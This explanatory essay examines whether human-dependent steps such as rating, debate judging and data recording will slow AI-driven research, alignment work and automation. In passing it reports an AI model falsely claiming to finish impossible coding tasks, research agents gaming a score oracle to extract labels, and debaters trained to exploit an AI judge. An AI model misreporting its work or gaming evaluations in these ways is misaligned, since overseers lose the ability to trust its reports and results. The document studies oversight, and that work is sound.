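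Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results reveal about the behaviour they care about, a step capability researchers can usually skip.

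### How far the premises hold

Alignment is about what people want, but researchers often know what that is without asking anyone. Bowkis and colleagues report that when OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it claimed to have finished them 29% of the time, and researchers don't need a survey to know that this is bad. Capability research can also be about what people want, as the votes in *RSI Arena* show. The two fields therefore differ in degree.

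Evidence about human values comes from people, but much of it already exists in writing. Irving and Askell wanted AI systems to learn facts from books and web pages, and value judgements from new human data. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels about harm with written principles and a model's judgements. People chose the principles, and the model had learned from human writing what words such as "ethical" and "polite" usually mean. A developer's written specification of how a model should behave draws on people in the same two ways.

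The public can help write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. The participants cast about 38,000 votes, which would take a little over 100 hours at ten seconds each, compared with 20,000 hours of human work for InstructGPT. However, 1,000 people in one country can't speak for everyone who uses a chatbot, and people who are outvoted may still disagree with the result.

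*Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people will have to keep giving input because their values change, and because AI is unlikely to work out what they want in completely new situations. That seems right, but it needn't cause much delay, because one survey can be used for several models.

It is harder to say whether people can oversee AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention and throughput, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Hiring more people would directly ease only the limits on attention and throughput, and would not correct a bias that the raters share.

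### Judging with the help of a debate

*Scalable oversight* means helping people judge AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person picks the winner. Developers could train the debaters by self-play, much as they train programs to play Go. Supporters of debate hope that it is harder for a debater to lie convincingly than for its opponent to expose the lie.

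Irving and Askell describe a simple debate in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel at the end. In informal games the honest debater usually won, by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller areas. But in a debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the mistake.

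Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability. A good judge would reach better conclusions with it, while a weak one would do worse because the debaters would learn to exploit the judge's biases. If so, debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and in 2019 nobody knew whether people were above it.

Experiments with human judges have since given mixed results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be lying. Debate between AIs made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. For the length of their arguments,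 the AI debaters used fewer than half as many quotations as the human debaters, and they often repeated the same ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after getting help from AI. AI debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3.

The newest results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements on a science or technology topic, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the debate experiments, they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Among the 92 people in the basic version, 19 switched from the wrong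 answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

| Debate | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, hidden story | A single adviser | 74% | 84% |
| AI debaters, hidden story | A single adviser | 80% | 78% |
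| AI debaters, science and technology | The same people beforehand | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, majority vote of three people | The same groups beforehand | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Debate clearly helped in the last two rows, but accuracy was still low. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 people the true figure behind the 57.6% could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. Voting in threes seemed to help, but having people discuss the debate for 3 to 10 minutes added nothing. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 were more accurate, at 74%, so a developer could accept those and send the rest to better-informed judges.

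Among AI judges, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger AI judges were more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate, probably because their training data contained the facts. Rahman and colleagues also found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Human judges evidently aren't needed for questions like these, but oversight matters most for questions nobody has answered yet, where an AI judge can't get the answer from its training data.

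These experiments use little human time. In Carro and colleagues' study, each debate was at most 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. If each session lasted 15 minutes, the roughly 690 people they recruited would have spent about 170 hours in total, and many could take part at once.

However, researchers have to repeat the experiments as debaters improve. In this study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued as instructed but had no training to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026 in which such training improved answers to mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit an AI judge. Trained debaters may find ways to exploit people too, and researchers can't discover those ways by testing untrained debaters.

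Written critiques are a simpler form of help. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in a summary when a model had written criticisms of it. The same research found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Critiques therefore have to improve at least as fast as the answers people are checking. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of oversight game between AI models. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four methods became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

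### Alignment research at software speed

Much alignment research involves no human judges, so its experiments can run as fast as the chips allow. In interpretability, researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its answers. Other researchers train a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, and then test whether their methods can detect it. Because they planted the flaw, they know the right answer without human labels. In an automated audit, one AI model puts another through difficult situations and an AI judge grades how it behaves.

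AI agents can also do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine of them a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's labels, and C is its accuracy after training with the correct labels. If W were 60%, S 75% and C 80%, the PGR would be 15/20, or 0.75.

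Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that the agents' best method also reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. But when Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no significant improvement. The agents may have relied on peculiarities of the small models and datasets they had.

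Their measure did rest on human labels. The main test drew on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings of chatbot answers, so a high PGR partly meant agreeing with the people who gave those ratings. But the ratings existed before the project began, so the agents never had to wait for a new one. The agents could request a score as often as they liked, and they abused this by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score went up, which let them work out the correct label. The team caught and disqualified such entries.

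A later project needed fewer human labels. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five benchmarks, which fixed rules or AI judges scored. The measure for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

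(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, is half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method, and they produced ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. But agents have the same advantage in real research, where they can also try many methods.

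In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours post-training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit covering the ten faults, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2.

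People still chose which faults to work on and chose or built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from thinking of ideas to designing and checking evaluations. That bottleneck may last for some time, since AI models recently designed tests for METR and its staff judged none of them useful.

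### Can people check only a small sample?

If AI does the research, people may need to check only a few crucial points. Suppose an AI system adds up a million numbers and a second system disputes the total. The first system gives the sum of each half of the list, and the second picks a half whose sum it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds the dispute is down to a single number, which a person can look up. A list of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

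*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more general version of this. It counts the bits of a debate's transcript that a judge has to inspect. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly constant amount of checking. Researchers already had a debate method that works for all problems that split into parts stably enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives one that does at least as well on these problems as any method that learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

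These proofs assume that the person's few verdicts are correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment some of the small questions will remain hard. For example, a judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new model that nobody has tampered with. Experts can disagree about that even when they all accept the experiment's results. And if developers train AIs by rewarding research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

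Combining the evidence is difficult too, because studies can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model is secretly working against its developer, and each study would miss such a model half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, with a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and makes every study fail. The chance of missing the problem is then about 10%, a hundred times as high. Someone who checked a sample of the studies could find each one well done and still miss the shared assumption.

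Small samples therefore work well when a dispute depends on something a person can look up, such as a number in a list or a line in a proof, but less well for deciding whether a whole body of evidence shows that a model is safe to release. Capability researchers must also combine uncertain evidence, but they can usually train the model and see whether they were right. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment, an overly optimistic judgement may lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

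### If capability research pulls ahead

Slow alignment work doesn't necessarily slow capability research. Suppose a developer produces a new model every 26 weeks, including three weeks of tests with people. If AI cuts the other 23 weeks to three, the tests take up half of a six-week cycle. The developer can keep the full tests, or test less and rely on results from the previous model. A company in a race has a strong reason to test less, so slow tests would probably lead to worse-tested models rather than slower progress.

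In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that automated research will speed up AI progress until people have very little time to notice problems and react. They therefore plan to use AI in oversight and may also hand more of the safety research over to it. Carlsmith (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can we safely automate alignment research* because human researchers are slow and scarce. He hopes AI systems can first do a great deal of experimental work, which would then help people safely automate the more conceptual part.

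*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that alignment research is limited mainly by institutions' capacity to do and use it, which smarter AI doesn't automatically increase. It disputes some forecasters' expectation that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The argument is plausible for decisions about whether to release a model, since people have to agree on how much evidence is enough. It is less convincing for finding ways to fix known faults, where AI agents have already produced useful methods within days.

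Developers can do some of the human work in advance. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI debaters so that researchers could study judges before AI systems could debate. They also hoped to find or train unusually good judges, because brief training in probability had improved forecasters' accuracy for at least a year. A developer could build a pool of such judges now and survey the public about its principles. But nobody can test whether those judges will see through a new model's arguments until the model exists. That test has to come between training and release, though with enough judges it might take only a day.

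## How much would these steps slow AI research done by AI?

A day of testing with people hardly delays a six-month project, but it takes up a seventh of a one-week project. The more AI speeds up the rest of the research, the more such steps matter. They probably won't stop AI from greatly speeding up AI research, because much of that research can go ahead without them. They are a bigger obstacle to developing capable robots and AI that can do most jobs.

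### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project spends a fraction w of its time on unavoidable waiting, and AI does the rest of the work s times as fast. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

In a ten-week project with two weeks of waiting, w is 0.2. If s is 10, the other eight weeks shrink to 0.8 weeks, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and the speed-up is 3.6. Even if the other work took no time, the two weeks of waiting would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

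| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if other work is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The share of time these steps take varies a lot between projects. In *RSI Arena*, the first round of voting took four of the 13 days, so faster AI could have shortened the exercise by a factor of 3.3 at most. Olmo 3's 56-day schedule included no waiting for people.

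Researchers can do other work while they wait. This helps only a little within one project, because the ten-week project would still need its two weeks of waiting, but it helps more when a team runs several projects at once. Before AI, a team that filled its waits with other projects could start one every eight weeks. With AI it could start one every 0.8 weeks, ten times as often, although each would still take 2.8 weeks from start to finish. The team would need ten times as many raters, but it could raise this throughput limit by spending more money. If each project depends on the result of the last, the team can't start the next one early, and the speed-up is again 3.6.

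Developers can also avoid part of the wait. If AI judges took over three-quarters of the human rating in the example, half a week of waiting would remain, and the project would take 1.3 weeks, a speed-up of 7.7 times.

### When more work can make up for a shortage

Economists describe such replacements with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a common one to AI research:

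Y = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of progress, K is the amount of the slow input, and L is the amount of research work, all measured relative to today. The weight w sets how important the slow input is, and ρ sets how easily more work can make up for a shortage of it. With K fixed at 1 and ρ at −1, the equation becomes the speed-up formula, with L in place of s. With K still at 1, the pace has a ceiling of w^(1/ρ) if ρ is below zero, however much work AI does, and no ceiling if ρ is zero or above.

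The table keeps w at 0.2 and K at 1.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the work | Pace with 1,000 times the work | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak substitution) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 4.9 | 20 | 25 |
| −0.2 | 5.8 | 97 | 3,125 |
| 0.5 (strong substitution) | 7.5 | 650 | none |

The most favourable ρ in the table gives about twice the pace of the least favourable with ten times the work, and 130 times the pace with a thousand times the work. Evidence from today's modest speed-ups therefore isn't enough to determine how fast AI research might eventually go.

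Forethought applies the formula to computing power instead of human data, and gives the two inputs equal weight. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. The estimate for US manufacturing, −0.4, gives a cap of about 6 times. Forethought considers values between −0.2 and 0 more likely for AI research, partly because the economic estimates describe adding more workers, not smarter ones. Better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold change.

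These reasons apply only partly to slow steps that involve people. A better learning method can get more out of each human judgement, much as better software gets more out of each chip. But a six-month trial takes six months however intelligent the AI is, so a limit set by duration is closer to the top row of the table, or worse. The ceilings are also sensitive to w. At ρ = −0.2, raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 3,125 to 32, so it would be unwise to treat any of the ceilings as a forecast.

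### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each with that person's skills but thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the five expected progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

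The five gave very different answers. One expected three years of progress to take two years, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three. A third thought the next three years of progress would come ten times as fast, but the next ten years of progress only about three times as fast. This fits another's view that easy improvements would run out before computing caught up.

The scenario has 900 times as much research work as before. With s = 900 in the speed-up formula, a speed-up of 2 implies that waiting takes up half of research time, and one of 20 implies about 5%. Most of this would be waiting for chips, since the researchers named experiments as the main bottleneck. Only one emphasised real-world data, which they said severely limits robotics and would arrive extremely slowly compared with the amount of thinking available. That researcher would have the AI researchers work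 on speeding up physical feedback, for example by designing better laboratories.

Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own contacts. The scenario also assumes that AI workers have exactly the same skills as the people they replace, so it leaves out the problem of teaching AI those skills.

### Why Davidson expects delay but not a halt

In a September 2026 Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson asks whether a lack of data could prevent a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. A company might lack *quantity* (more data like what it already has), *quality* (better demonstrations of skills its data already covers) or *coverage* (data on skills its data doesn't show at all).

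Davidson doesn't expect quantity to matter much, because better software means getting the same ability from less data as well as less computing.

Data quality is a harder problem. Davidson describes a *human-quality ceiling*, the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. Filtering web pages and hiring specialists can bring training data closer to this ceiling, but to go above it, AI has to make the data itself. For example, a model might think about a problem for a long time and produce an answer that is used to train the next model, or it might invent practice tasks harder than any existing software project. Davidson thinks this will work, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. But it takes a lot of computing power, so there should be a one-time slowdown in progress as AI passes the ceiling. Training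 data in some fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

The coverage problem arises when AI invents new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer mainly from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. A technique that AI invented last week would have no such material, and current models learn little from a handful of papers. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods, invent better ones, and then be worse than people at using them. Davidson calls this disadvantage the *paradigm tax*. A company could have AI write the missing tutorials and examples, although models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. The paradigm tax should disappear once AI learns from as little data as people do.

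Davidson argues that these delays lengthen each step but don't change whether each step is faster than the last. In an invented example, AI research takes 12 months to reach the next level of ability, and each later level takes half as long as the one before. To show how the argument works and where it might fail, the table compares a delay that makes every step 50% longer with a fixed two-month wait at every step.

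| Step | No extra cost | 50% longer | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The five steps take almost three years in both of the slower cases. When every step is 50% longer, their length keeps halving, so all the steps after these five together add only about another month. With a fixed wait, no step can take less than two months, so the acceleration eventually stops. Davidson's argument holds for delays that shrink as AI improves, as the time needed to write tutorials would, but not for a fixed wait.

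AI research seems to contain few long waits of this kind. Rating a model's answers takes days, and nobody has to finish a six-month trial before designing the next model. A government or company could add a fixed wait by requiring long safety tests before each release, but research could carry on without any release unless the requirement also applied to models used internally.

Davidson would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before it starts, when a shortage of data on how to do research might significantly delay AI that can do research unaided. A related problem, which he treats as one of computing, is that some new methods help only in larger training runs, and a company can't do those without more hardware. In September he thought this could plausibly block an intelligence explosion, but by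 November he thought it would slow one only slightly.

### Can AI learn most jobs in months?

An AI system that is very good at AI research would still have to learn other fields. Davidson argues that it would first invent a learning method as efficient as a person's, and that such methods carry over well between fields. The AlphaZero method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer was developed for language and is now also used for images, sound and robot control. People can learn physics and medicine even though the human brain didn't evolve for either.

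These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but the argument also needs it to work there with little data. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each game and played millions of games. Transformers can control robots, yet companies still record hundreds of thousands of hours of data to train them. People are better evidence because they do learn new jobs quickly. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. That figure leaves out the nearly 80,000 waking hours a 16-year-old has already spent learning about roads, objects and other people. Even so, the total is far less than what today's AI needs, and an AI system could get an equivalent background from pretraining.

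Davidson proposes a sensible test in which a company would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and then see how quickly it masters very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or an old government computer system. The company would also try the method on a few real-world tasks. If it needed little data for all of these, the case for quick learning elsewhere would be much stronger. Companies could run this test before they recorded anyone.

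Davidson estimates that in four months, 1,000 people could record about 300 years of experience of one job. That is roughly 670,000 working hours, more than Generalist AI had recorded for its robots by April 2026. Covering 1,000 kinds of job would take a million people, which is a large project but feasible, since the Chinese retailer JD.com alone plans to involve 600,000 people in recording.

Recording a thousand people for four months would still show only the work done in those four months. Accountants who record from May to August may never close a year's books, and a teacher's recording would end long before anyone knew whether the pupils had remembered the lessons. Companies can fill some of these gaps with old records, but for others they would have to wait. The recordings would also show how customers and pupils respond to a person, and they might respond differently to an AI system.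 Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate for jobs where results come quickly and are easy to see, such as processing invoices, but too short for jobs where the important results take a year. Davidson himself expects a slower process for skills specific to one role, where AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

Employers may also refuse to let AI companies train on their data. Many believe their data protects them from competitors, and AI vendors currently win business by promising not to train on it. Davidson replies that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, perhaps in shares. It could also train a system that only the owner may use, though learning would be slower than if many companies pooled their data. He expects that once one company in an industry adopts AI, the others will find it hard to hold out. He guesses that in competitive industries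 AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion. This guess excludes the many people who work in hospitals, schools and government offices where competition is weak.

### What the sceptics dispute

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disputes the first part of this account. He told Transformer that a lack of data will slow the automation of AI research itself. Running a research programme takes many skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down, such as coordinating dozens of projects or operating a huge computing cluster. Better learning methods don't help without data on these skills.

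Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He suspects that companies would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt wouldn't work, and that people would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Small delays like these could stretch the takeoff by several years. He also expects automated researchers to be worst at inventing entirely new approaches, which an intelligence explosion would probably need.

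A software explosion by definition doesn't need new chips, so chipmaking isn't a good test of one. Reed's point about failed first attempts is stronger, because it applies to any new source of data, and the four-month estimate leaves no time for a second attempt. Davidson partly agrees with Reed about the early period, so they disagree mostly about how long the delays would last.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, made a different objection in 2025. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to make research 100 times as fast or more. Lambert argues that researchers spend much of their time looking through data, forming hunches and making expensive bets on them. In Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach instruction following also improved mathematics and reasoning. Nobody had aimed for that,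 so he doubts that AI could find such improvements by trying to raise a score. He also says progress in robotics is slow and laborious, and expects the same when reinforcement learning moves into other real-world tasks.

A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely replied that AI would only have to become better than people at the whole job of research, even if the job stayed just as messy. The reader also thought *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the first stage, and expected excellent AI programmers to make research about three times as fast rather than five.

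The reply is logically sound, but it depends on AI being able to learn the judgement that Lambert describes, and records of that judgement are scarce. Luck may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because a system that can run many more small experiments will make more lucky finds, provided it measures enough different abilities to notice them. Lambert expected no obvious acceleration in AI progress for at least a few years, and the evidence from 2026 counts against that part of his forecast.

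Transformer reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars. Developers hoped the cars would improve by practice, as game-playing programs do, but safety limited the speed of each round of learning, so the process took decades instead of hours. This is strong evidence about jobs where mistakes hurt people, but weaker evidence about AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time.

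### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used to be a sceptic. Transformer's July 2026 article reports that he suspected models would need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every skill. By November he had changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

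AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel grants that AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe works best, and they can measure that. Many advances also come from persistently combining known ideas. A researcher friend of his argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

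In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that current models still can't do most jobs and are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, for example, can't edit his videos. His earlier worry about needing data from every field therefore still applies, but he now believes that automated researchers will solve the problem by finding better learning methods, rather than companies solving it by collecting the data.

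Cindy Wu disagrees with Patel, arguing that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat, which takes carefully made data and practice tasks. Patel replies that good measures already exist. Researchers could test how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that data has improved mainly because AI researchers have filtered it and generated synthetic data, which they can do without expertise in other fields.

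For that, Patel relies on his September experiment with Jerry Han on old recipes and new datasets, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). The experiment covered only pretraining, however, while Wu's practice tasks belong to post-training, where companies pay for specialists. Patel's measures would be enough to guide research on learning methods, but they wouldn't show whether a model gives good legal advice.

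### Has AI research already sped up?

The most direct evidence so far is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate covers well-defined tasks and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

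If unavoidable waiting takes up a share w of research time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/w. So if AI caused a full doubling, waiting took up at most half of the time. If the true speed-up was only 1.1, the share could have been as high as 91%, which rules out very little. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the doubling is evidence against the view that extra research work hardly helps without faster growth in computing, but doesn't test the more moderate view that computing limits progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, though Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific ones.

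A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running collection of notes, suggests another cause, which is that Anthropic may have been late in getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's models had a similar change of pace in late 2025. METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. Outsiders can't settle it while most of the evidence is confidential.

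Pretraining progress has sped up too. A model's *loss* is the average of −ln p over text it hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

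AI assistance isn't the only possible cause here either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research, mostly by people, and the company could then quickly use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. That would produce a sudden drop in loss followed by a return to a slower trend, whereas continued help from AI should keep the loss falling quickly. The figures for 2027 should help distinguish these explanations.

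Even if AI did cause the drop in loss, it happened in a part of AI development where people cause little delay. Loss also doesn't reflect most of what post-training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which needs practice tasks that specialists often help to build. Loss could keep falling at its new pace while a shortage of those tasks slowed the rest of AI development.

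### Faster research, most jobs and capable robots

People often treat these as a single forecast, but each one depends on different slow steps.

| Forecast | Slow steps that bear on it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Recording how researchers work, building practice tasks, checking models with people | Throughput |
| AI masters most jobs | Recording workplaces, practising with real customers and pupils, waiting for long-term results | Throughput and duration |
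| Robots do most physical work | Recording movements, testing on real robots, waiting for parts to wear, showing that accidents are rare | Throughput, duration and exposure |

These steps would slow AI research less than other kinds of work, because an AI company already employs the experts, owns the workplace and can score many of the results with software. The delay is most likely to come while people are still supplying the skills AI lacks. Once AI can do the research unaided, the supply of chips will probably limit it more than these steps do.

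For most jobs, faster AI research helps indirectly, by producing systems that need less data. It can't supply the data itself, replace the need for an employer's permission or reveal early how a year-long project ends. Some work will stay slow whoever does it, such as testing medicines against ageing, which might take 60 years according to Transformer's article.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by next year.

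Robots already fold laundry with occasional help, and companies have recorded a great deal of it, so one more year may well be enough. A robot that can repair the plumbing in any house needs data from far more places. It also has to keep working for years as its parts wear, and its owner will want evidence that it rarely causes floods. Better learning methods would reduce the amount of recording needed, and more robots would provide the evidence sooner, but someone would have to build them first.
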